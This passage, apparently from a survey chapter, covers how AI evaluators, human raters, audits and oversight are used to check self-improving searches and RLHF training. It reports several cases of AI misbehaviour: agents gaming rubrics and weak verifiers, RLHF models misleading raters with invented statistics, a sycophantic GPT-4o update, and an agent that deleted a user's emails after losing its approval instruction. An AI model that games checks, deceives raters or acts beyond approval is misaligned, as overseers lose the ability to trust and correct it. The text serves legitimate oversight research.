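The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of the papers from its own search's writers. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the lenient reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Half of the 100 test papers had an accept decision, so these figures imply that it rejected 19 of the 50 good papers, up from 12 for its predecessor, and accepted 1 of the 50 bad ones, down from 4.

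Equal acceptance rates don't prove that a reviewer judges fairly, because an accurate reviewer would accept fewer machine-written papers if they were worse on average. Nobody checked whether the papers in the pool deserved rejection, yet the score treats every one of them as a mistake. Still, the pool tests reviewers on what the search has recently produced, which the anchor can't do.

### Fewer labels

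The Red Queen method needs many labelled examples for each evaluator it replaces. Three other systems from 2026 use fewer labels or use them for fewer purposes.

| Method | What the outside labels do | How a new evaluator takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Decide every replacement | It must beat the old one on the anchor |
| Double Ratchet | Ten guide the search, and a hidden set audits the result | It must agree with the ten and fit the consensus on unlabelled outputs |
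| DUET | Choose which saved version to keep and when to stop | It takes over after a small edit, every second round |
| Verify by Doing | Nothing | A fixed reviewer must prefer its report in both orders |

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a system for tasks with no ready-made measure of success. Its evaluator combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. The search evolves these combinations alongside the agent's skills and checks them against just ten labelled examples.

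Ten examples are too few to rule out luck. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time gets all ten right in about 11% of cases, so about two of 20 unrelated evaluators of this quality would look perfect. This is why the hidden set matters, since the search never reads it and so can't fit evaluators to it.

On coding, database queries and report writing, Zhang and colleagues' agents achieved 88–110% of the improvement that the same search produced when it was scored with true answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the protections around the anchor, the evaluator stopped detecting anything meaningful.

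The anchor did not prevent every failure. While learning to write reports, the agent found ways to game the rubric, and only an independent judge detected this. Adding one detector fixed the problem. Another judge then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it picked a winner.

### Taking turns

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improves the prompts of a solver and a grader in alternate rounds. In each round, the solver attempts a batch of tasks and the grader scores and criticises the results. An update agent then compares the criticism with the files and actions the solver produced, and makes a few edits to one of the two prompts. The number of edits allowed falls as training goes on. Changing one prompt at a time makes it easier to see what each edit did.

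These updates use no reference answers. After each round, the researchers test both prompts on a labelled validation set to decide which versions to keep and when to stop. They report similar results from a fixed-length run without this set.

DUET's solver beat the solvers that two other methods had trained against a fixed grader on all four benchmarks. On financial questions, for example, it scored 96.5% against 94.0% and 94.4%. A more demanding comparison used DUET's own procedure with each benchmark's official evaluator as a fixed grader. DUET with an evolving grader did slightly better on two benchmarks, equally well on one and worse on the other, so the evolving grader was roughly as useful as the official one.

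The grader seemed to improve more when the solver was also changing. On pairs of answers to the financial questions, its agreement with the official evaluator rose from 67.9% to 75.0%, but only to 68.8% when the researchers froze the solver. This fits the earlier finding that evaluators learn more from the current policy's outputs.

It is less clear that better grading caused the better solving. When the researchers replaced DUET's way of choosing tasks with a simple rotation, the grader's agreement fell to 62.7%, below its starting point, yet the solver still reached 95.9%. When they started from deliberately harmful prompts, the grader barely improved (68.0% to 68.8%), while the solver rose from 91.1% to 95.8%. The update agent examines the solver's work directly, so some of the improvement may not depend on the grader's scores. The study also relied on the benchmarks' own evaluators, with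 no human judgements.

### Checking work without outside feedback

In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent has six attempts at a task and gets no outside labels, such as benchmark scores or reference answers, while it works. The method improves both an Actor, which does the task, and an Evaluator, which checks the work. The first two attempts provide a starting point, and each of the two later rounds has five steps.

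1. The current Actor and a proposed new version each attempt the task.
2. The current Evaluator and a proposed new version inspect the same attempts. They use tools to do so, for instance by reading spreadsheet cells or looking up saved records.
3. A fixed reviewer compares the two Evaluators' reports for evidence and relevance. It does this twice, with the order reversed, and the new Evaluator takes over only if it wins both times.
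4. The system uses the chosen Evaluator's findings to select the best attempt so far, which may be an old one.
5. The new Actor takes over only if its own fresh attempt is the one selected, with clear support in two separate comparisons.

An editor then proposes changes for the next round. The task requirements, the reviewer and the rules for accepting changes stay fixed, and both the Actor and the Evaluator return to their original versions when the next task begins.

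The inspections replace labels. In one task, the Actor failed to open a contact list in both early attempts, so it sent no emails. The Evaluator found another way to read the list. The editor turned this method into an instruction for the Actor and a new check for the Evaluator to run whenever an Actor reports that something is unavailable. On the next attempt, the Actor sent the emails.

On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, the method completed 37.0%. Choosing among six attempts with the original Evaluator gave 31.2%, and a search that could see the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%. Freezing the Evaluator's instructions while keeping its tools gave 35.4%, and removing the inspections gave 34.3%. Changing the Evaluator therefore helped, but inspecting the actual results of the work helped more.

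Lin and colleagues also tested an adapted Red Queen method, which completed 33.7%. This is not a fair test of the original because the adaptation had no labelled anchor, the original's main safeguard. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that six attempts may be too few for a tree search.

The method's rules rejected 89.3% of proposed Actors whose output was worse than the output it was compared with, against 71.2% for the adapted Red Queen method. Even so, about 22% of the accepted changes that made a measurable difference made the output worse.

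One model played every role, so the Actor, Evaluator and reviewer could all misread the same evidence. In an invoicing task, the Evaluator mistook the time a file was saved for the date of the report. It put all six invoices in the most overdue category, and the system replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The save time found by inspection was real, but the fixed reviewer had no label that would expose the misreading.

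Starting afresh with each task keeps such errors from building up, but it also means the experiment can't show what would happen if an Evaluator kept its changes for hundreds of rounds with no outside check. Lin and colleagues say longer runs remain untested.

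## Keeping people in the loop

The Evaluator that used a file's save time as the date of a report had no outside label to correct it. A bookkeeper might have seen the mistake immediately. In iterated RLHF, people supply labels between rounds, and they can also steer or supervise a search while it runs. They then become part of the evaluator, along with their speed, cost, changing tastes and blind spots.

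### Breeding pictures by eye

In *interactive evolution*, a program proposes variations and a person chooses which ones breed. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe a large example, Picbreeder, a website they opened to the public in August 2007.

The site shows a user 15 images. A small network draws each one by taking the position of every pixel and returning a colour. The user picks the images that appeal, and the program combines and mutates their networks to make new ones, sometimes adding parts so the pictures can become more intricate. Users can publish results they like. Other users can then *branch* a published image, which means they continue breeding from it while the original stays available.

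Picbreeder's only goal was to find images that interested at least one person, so a user's choice was almost the same thing as true quality. This makes it an unusually favourable case for human evaluators, whose main weakness there was fatigue.

Secretan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that one person usually continues interactive evolution for 10 to 20 generations. The median image on Picbreeder took 11 generations in the session that produced it, but 135 when its ancestors are included. Of the 763 top-rated images, only 2% had taken 20 generations or fewer in total. Users could branch from existing images, so each could stop when tired without ending the search.

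Pooling votes worked far less well. The Living Image Project, a similar site, moved to the next generation only after 300 votes, and it completed just 25 generations in 14 months. Voters with different tastes also had no way to coordinate, so their votes could cancel each other out.

Branching still needs people who are willing to take part. By August 2010, Picbreeder had received over 85,000 visits but had only about 500 registered users. The ten users who published most had produced over half of the top-rated images, so the community's taste was largely that of a few enthusiasts.

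### Turning a discovery into a target

One of the site's best-known images is a skull, which users reached in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made six user-bred images targets for Picbreeder's own software and replaced the user's choice with an automatic score for closeness to the target.

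The software consistently failed to repeat its own results. It reproduced the simpler images only with networks much larger than the original ones, and never reproduced the more complex images. When images are scored on their resemblance to a skull, a doughnut gets no credit, so the search discards the steps that had originally led to the skull.

Picbreeder's users had an advantage because they could recognise something worth keeping when nobody had specified it in advance. This doesn't show that people are better at reaching a given target. The users had not set out to make a skull, and Woolley and Stanley describe trying to breed a particular kind of image as futile.

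Even human approval can be too narrow a basis for selection. On Picbreeder, top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated offspring as the average image. But most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated, and the site would have lost those parents if it had kept only its top-rated images.

### A model in place of the users

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new run of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which can interpret images and don't get tired, made the choices. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, reports how varied the published images were, judged by their appearance and by model-generated captions. The models' figures are averages over six runs with Gemini 2.5.

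| Who chose the images | Range of appearance | Range of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default setting | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, longer memory | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model, 1,000 agents | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

In the default setting, the model's choices produced hardly more variety than random ones. Using 1,000 agents brought the range close to that of the human archive, but some of the agents' images were fine, repetitive patterns. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* compares these to images that a network scores with high confidence but people can't recognise. The model didn't tire as people do, but it could fixate on one kind of image. In one run with a longer memory, every image on the top-rated list was the lid of a drinks can, and the model had given each one a perfect score.

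### Asking people what counts as different

People can also judge how outputs differ while a program scores their quality. A *quality diversity* search sorts its results into a grid, with similar results in the same cell, and keeps the best one in each cell. Developers normally have to specify what counts as similar. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead learn this from human judgements and update it as the search progresses.

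1. An evaluator sees three results, A, B and C, and decides whether B or C is more like A.
2. The system learns to place results on a map so that those judged similar are close together. The map supplies the grid.
3. The search fills the grid with the best results it can find.
4. The system draws new trios from the grid, collects fresh judgements and adjusts the map.
5. It sorts the current results again on the new map, and the search continues.

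If the evaluator says that A is more like B, the penalty in step 2 is

max(0, m + distance(A, B) − distance(A, C))

where m is a safety margin. Suppose m is 1 and the map puts A 3 units from B but only 2 from C. The penalty is 2, and it falls to zero once C is at least one unit further from A than B is.

The first judgements are about random, mostly poor results and are a weak guide to differences among good ones. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing their method with a version that learned its map once, at the start. They used the correct map to score each search on the quality and variety of everything it found. On a simulated robot arm, updating the map raised the score from 54.5 to 72.5, close to the 74.8 of a search that had the correct map throughout. In a maze, it raised the score from 35.6 to 42.0, against 42.7 with the correct map. The benefit was less consistent in the final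 grids. In the maze, the updated version's final grid had wider coverage but scored slightly lower than the fixed version's (22.5 against 23.7).

Software answered all the similarity questions in these loops, with no person involved. For the arm and the maze, it was a program that knew the correct positions, and in a third test, on generated images, it was a model trained on human judgements. The experiments therefore support updating the map but give little evidence about whether tired or inconsistent raters could supply the updates. The method also leaves the quality score fixed, so a search could still exploit the score's errors within every cell.

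### The case for human oversight

Oversight matters more when the search produces agents or scientific discoveries instead of pictures. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses *open-ended* searches, which are meant to keep producing new things rather than reach a fixed target. Designers choose the incentives and conditions of such a search but influence its products only indirectly. Biological evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control.

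Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could select what survives, change the incentives during the run, stop an agent that is about to do harm, or breed safer versions of what the search has produced. There is some precedent for such breeding, since breeders have made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But interventions in complex systems can also go badly wrong. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers offer few confident recommendations and acknowledge that constant human input could make a search too expensive to run.

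*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), makes a stronger case. It defines an open-ended system as one whose outputs keep getting harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, while an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. A reviewer's approval of today's outputs is therefore weak evidence about much later ones, and the reviewer has to keep learning, much as a reward model needs retraining.

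They want people to monitor outputs, decide which ones the search can build on, and intervene when something looks unsafe. Since people can't inspect everything, lightweight automatic monitors could screen all outputs and pass the worrying ones to reviewers. Developers could also limit how much the outputs change from one step to the next, which would slow the search to a pace reviewers can follow.

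A requirement for human approval also has to stay in force while the system runs. Sheth and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an agent platform, had instructions to ask its user before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The approval requirement had existed only as text in the agent's memory. A lock in the email program, outside the agent's control, would not have depended on that memory.

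### What review costs a search

Both papers describe a tension between control and creativity. Sheth and colleagues go further, arguing that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their main example is OpenClaw, whose registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This one case shows that safety can lag behind growth, but doesn't prove that it must. Better tools for reviewers might improve safety without slowing anything down.

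One objection to human review is that it limits the speed of a search. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a search for mathematical programs that needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. If a person spent three minutes reviewing each iteration, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer. At $3 per judgement, it would cost $3 million.

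Human review may also limit novelty, because people can dismiss an idea before its value is clear. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that AI researchers overlooked the potential of deep neural networks for many years. A panel that approved only directions it found promising might have ended that research early. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the view that safety constraints could be ineffective, or so restrictive that the benefits of open-ended search are lost. They reply that they do not want broad limits, and that low-stakes uses such as art and games can tolerate more freedom than medicine or robotics.

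How much human involvement constrains a search depends on what people have to decide. When people choose every parent, as Picbreeder's users did, the whole search is limited by their speed and shaped by their taste. If they only had to approve irreversible actions, such as deleting emails, most of the search would be unaffected. But when people make only a few decisions, the system depends heavily on those decisions being right.

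### Whether raters stay reliable

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Raters then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which version they were judging. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

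| Task | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. In the first row, raters did worse than random guessing after training. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort does not explain the result.

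Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories were cut short during training. In about 86–88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

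Chandna and colleagues repeated the training from the second row of the table, but with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had found almost no gain. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. Wen replied that the limited information reflected how human judges had worked in earlier research.

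The critics did not repeat the study with people, so they have not shown that raters would judge the repaired model well. The original raters did approve more wrong answers, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has nearly so large an effect. It illustrates a narrower danger, in which the policy can't find the right answer and the reward favours answers that sound right. That could also happen without a coding mistake, on problems too hard for both the policy and its evaluator.

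### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may like each flattering answer when they rate it, even if a month of such answers leaves them worse off.

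Before release, the automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it released the model.

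The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, it will raise those ratings in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more independent, but they had only an impression to weigh against the numbers.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback. OpenAI's account includes no figures for how much each signal contributed, so outsiders can't check its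 explanation.

### Models that help people judge

If people can't judge difficult outputs unaided, other models might help them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a systematic version of this idea, *recursive reward modelling*, in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*.

1. People train models on tasks whose results they can judge directly, using reward models.
2. For a harder task, they split the work of judging into easier parts and use the earlier models for those.
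3. People combine this help into a verdict and use such verdicts to train a reward model for the harder task.
4. The model trained against that reward can then help people judge something harder still.

To judge a novel, for instance, a person might use one model to summarise the plot and others to check the grammar or follow how a character develops, but would still decide whether the novel was good. The proposal assumes that judging is easier than producing, and that small errors do not build up from one level to the next. A summary that leaves out a plot hole would mislead the person, and a reward model trained on that person's verdict could then reward the next model for writing such holes.

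Experiments with one level of help have been encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read in full. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that people working with a model caught about as many programming errors as the model did alone, and reported fewer errors that didn't exist. But the help has to come from a model that is trained to be accurate or that faces an opponent. People became worse at checking the work of the "sneaky" prover that Kirchner and colleagues had trained to deceive a verifier.

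Models are much less useful for judging research proposals, which, unlike these tasks, usually have no definite answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs on AI safety. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, so even the best result is only modest evidence of skill. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. General progress in AI may therefore do little to improve this kind of judgement, though 92 pairs are too few to be sure.

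Human judgment is also a limit. People agree with the experts on only 77% of pairs, so an evaluator trained on one person's choices will learn many that the experts would reject.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists who use AI already report a similar imbalance between producing ideas and checking them. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

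The survey recorded impressions, and a backlog can grow without any drop in testing. If a laboratory can test eight ideas a month and produces ten, its backlog grows by two a month, or by twelve if AI raises production to twenty. The laboratory may still gain if AI also helps it choose the best eight, but the *TASTE* results suggest that it can't yet rely on a model to make that choice.

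## Checking an evaluator with fresh labels and audits

Expert time is scarce, so developers would like to recheck an evaluator without new expert judgements. They already have the labels from earlier rounds and a full record of the evaluator's verdicts during training. Mathematical results show limits on how much developers can learn from either about the search's current outputs.

### Reweighting old labels

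*Importance weighting* lets a sample from one distribution stand in for a sample from another. In an invented example, the original policy wrote 80% short answers and 20% long ones, and the current policy does the reverse. The evaluator judges 95% of short answers correctly but only 60% of long ones. On 100 labelled answers from the original policy, its accuracy is 88%. To estimate its accuracy on the current policy's answers, developers give each labelled answer y the weight

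weight(y) = new(y) / old(y)

Each short answer gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each long one gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted accuracy is 67%, which is the right figure for the current policy, obtained without any new labels. But the estimate now depends mostly on the 20 long answers, so it is noisier.

For a pair of answers, the weight is the product of the two ratios. Ackermann and colleagues retrain a reward model with these weights and call the method off-policy corrected reward modelling.

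1. The original policy writes pairs of answers, a gold reward model labels them, and the researchers train a reward model on the labels.
2. They train the policy against this reward model on 100,000 samples.
3. They calculate how likely the current policy would be to write each old answer, then train a new reward model on the same pairs with the new weights.
4. They continue training the policy. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy as it was at the last retraining, because that is where the new reward model should be accurate.

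The table shows how often the gold reward model rated the final policy's answers higher than reference answers. The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two reward models in turn | Three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
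| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The retraining needed no new labels and made the run about 19% longer. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the reweighting. Exact weights vary so wildly that the researchers flattened them, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. With their settings, a pair could count at most about 0.2% more than one whose probability had not changed, and a pair that had become 10⁴⁰ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.91. In a separate comparison with one run per version, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the full method reached 71.7%, and moving the reference point of the KL penalty without retraining reached 67.5%.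 About two thirds of the gain therefore came without reweighting. The researchers don't report a version that retrained with equal weights, so the other third may come partly from retraining itself or from chance.

### How far old labels can stretch

Flattening was probably unavoidable. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that an accurate estimate generally takes about e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one in nats. The result applies when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, as they often do in large systems.

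If D is the divergence of the new policy from the old one, a typical output of the new policy is about e^D times as likely as it was under the old one. The old policy therefore produces outputs like it only about once in e^D attempts, and a much smaller sample will probably contain none. Pairs of such outputs are even rarer, because both answers have to resemble the new policy's, which doubles the divergence.

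| Divergence per answer | Labelled answers needed | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 3 | 7 |
| 3 nats | 20 | 400 |
| 6 nats | 400 | 160,000 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 485 million |

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), which derives its conditions separately, applies conditions of this kind in both directions, so a fixed number of labels also limits how far the new distribution can move. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs, enough for a move of about 6 nats per answer, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policies moved more than 200 nats.

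Developers need separate samples to measure rare mistakes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem's version for rare events, in which the relevant divergence is between the old distribution and the new one restricted to the event. To estimate how often the current policy makes a rare mistake, developers need at least enough old labels for the original policy to have made it about once. If the original policy made the mistake once in a million answers, they need at least about a million labels.

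It can be hard to tell from a sample that it is too small. The usual check is to estimate the variance of the result from the same sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis used counts of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin to make an estimate for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small even though the real error showed that the result was unreliable. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, which worked better in their examples, but they also describe a case where this fails. Suppose the old distribution covers N outputs equally and the new one puts about half its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that output, all the weights are equal and nothing looks wrong. An exploit that the original policy almost never wrote would be just as hard to notice.

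Developers of language models have the advantage that they can sample from the current policy and measure the divergence directly. This tells them when the old labels no longer cover the policy's answers, but they still need someone to judge the new ones.

### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

A run also produces thousands of fresh verdicts, but in general developers can't detect the evaluator's mistakes by studying them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The proof concerns a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but may also accept some wrong ones, called accepted errors here.

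Two hypothetical training runs, A and B, have the same starting policy, prompts, verifier and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in run A, but some are wrong in run B. At each step, both runs draw the same prompt and produce the same answer, and the verifier gives the same verdict. The two policies therefore receive the same update and remain identical, so the records of the two runs match however long training lasts.

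A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so it detects errors in B exactly as often as it raises a false alarm in A. This is true even if the record includes the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

Even if we know that errors exist, we can't use the record to identify them. Consider a third run, C, with the same record, in which B's accepted errors are correct and its accepted correct answers are wrong. Any guess about whether a particular accepted answer is correct will be right in one of these two runs and wrong in the other, and any change to the policy that reduces errors in B also reduces correct answers in C. A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it depends only on the current and reference policies.

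The proof rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still succeed in a particular case. The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues calculated from a policy's own probabilities coincided with the policy's decline on their medical and science questions. A training record can't show whether it would do so on another task. Knowledge of the task itself resolves this uncertainty, because anyone who can add can rule out the run in which 2 + 2 = 5 is a correct answer.

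All accepted answers earn the same reward, so common errors influence the policy more than rare ones. Moya and colleagues simulated a policy that started with two thirds of its answers accepted. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, acceptance and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### Correcting the policy with audits

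An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the policy directly.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts and the verifier accepts or rejects each answer.
2. Developers audit each accepted answer with a fixed probability. If the probability is a quarter, every error they find counts as four, to stand in for the ones they didn't check.
3. They estimate g, the direction of parameter change that raises acceptance fastest, and h, the direction that raises accepted errors fastest.
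4. They remove from h the part that lies along g and subtract the rest from the ordinary update:

new update = ordinary update − λ × (h − ((g · h)/(g · g)) g)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Because of the removal in step 4, a small enough correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if accepted errors become rarer while acceptance does not fall, correct answers must become more common.

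The guarantee assumes that the verifier and the prompts stay fixed, that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, that audit labels are exact, and that the audits cover every error the policy produces. It also assumes that the correction outweighs the pull towards errors throughout training and that the probabilities change smoothly. Audits that miss some errors can still be enough if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the ones they miss.

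The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits according to a table of rules to produce a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only its last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Training lasted 20 rounds of 16 answers. The figures after training are averages over five runs.

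| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| No audits | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Every accepted answer audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

A developer watching only the verifier would have thought the unaudited run was as successful as the others. The removal in step 4 did not matter for the final result. A simpler version that subtracts all of h reached 96.1% with a quarter of accepted answers audited. But with full audits it improved more slowly at first, with 65.6% correct after five rounds, compared with 85.0% for the original.

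This was an easy case for audits. The researchers had deliberately taught the model to copy hints, so more than half of the accepted answers were wrong from the start, nearly a third of all answers were right, and there was one obvious exploit. If only 0.1% of accepted answers had been wrong, 72 audits would have had a 7% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

### When the verifier changes too

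The proof assumes a fixed verifier, while the schemes in earlier sections keep changing theirs. The same reasoning still applies if a verifier retrains only on its own past verdicts, because the retraining is identical in runs A and B and their records still match. Changing the verifier helps only when the change adds outside information, as CARE's reference answers did.

Updating the verifier also makes acceptance rates hard to compare. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct and accepted, and another 30% are wrong but accepted. A better verifier still accepts the correct answers but rejects two thirds of those wrong ones, so the acceptance rate drops from 90% to 70% although the policy has not changed. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 33% to 14%, so an error rate measured before the update no longer applies.

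If the new verifier rejects some correct answers, developers have to audit rejected answers as well. Moya and colleagues note that training may then eliminate those correct answers, so total correctness can fall even as accepted errors fall.

### How many audits to make

If a share p of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that n random audits find at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives roughly 3/p. The last column assumes three minutes per audit.

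| Accepted outputs that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |

If 299 audits find no errors, that is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but little evidence about whether it is 0.5% or zero. Developers need more audits to measure an error rate than to find a single error. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, they would need about 1,500.

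These figures assume that auditors never miss an error. If they catch only half of the errors, the required sample doubles from 299 to 598. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study approved about half of the wrong outputs they saw.

Developers can save effort by auditing suspicious outputs more often, such as those on which two evaluators disagree. To estimate the overall error rate, they have to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they audit half of the suspicious outputs and 1% of the rest, an error in the suspicious group counts as two errors and an error elsewhere counts as 100. A single error found outside the suspicious group can therefore dominate the estimate, and the estimate doesn't cover outputs that had no chance of selection.

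### When to audit again

An audit describes the policy that wrote the audited outputs, so it can go out of date as the policy changes. Moya and colleagues use a standard inequality that also limits how fast this can happen. If the policy has moved by K nats, the share of its outputs that are accepted errors can have changed by at most √(K/2). A move of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and a move of 2 nats allows any change. RLHF often moves the policy by tens of nats, so this limit can't justify long gaps between audits.

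In the digit experiment without audits, correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2% in 20 rounds, so a check every 20 rounds would have found the problem only after the full drop. Spreading 300 audits over ten checkpoints gives the same overall chance of catching an error present throughout as doing them all at once, and it can also catch one that appears halfway through. However, the 30 audits at each checkpoint can reliably detect only error rates of about 10% or higher.

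Extra audits make sense after events that are likely to bring unfamiliar outputs, such as a new evaluator, a sudden rise in scores or a large shift in the search since the last audit. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's doubling schedule adds little overhead, but if developers used it for audits, the later gaps would be long enough for a new exploit to dominate the search.

### How a test set wears out

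Developers usually reuse the same labelled test set, which becomes a problem when they choose the next evaluator based on earlier scores. With 738 labels, they can measure one evaluator's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. About 2,100 labels are enough to do this for 1,000 evaluators, but only if all 1,000 were fixed before anyone saw a score.

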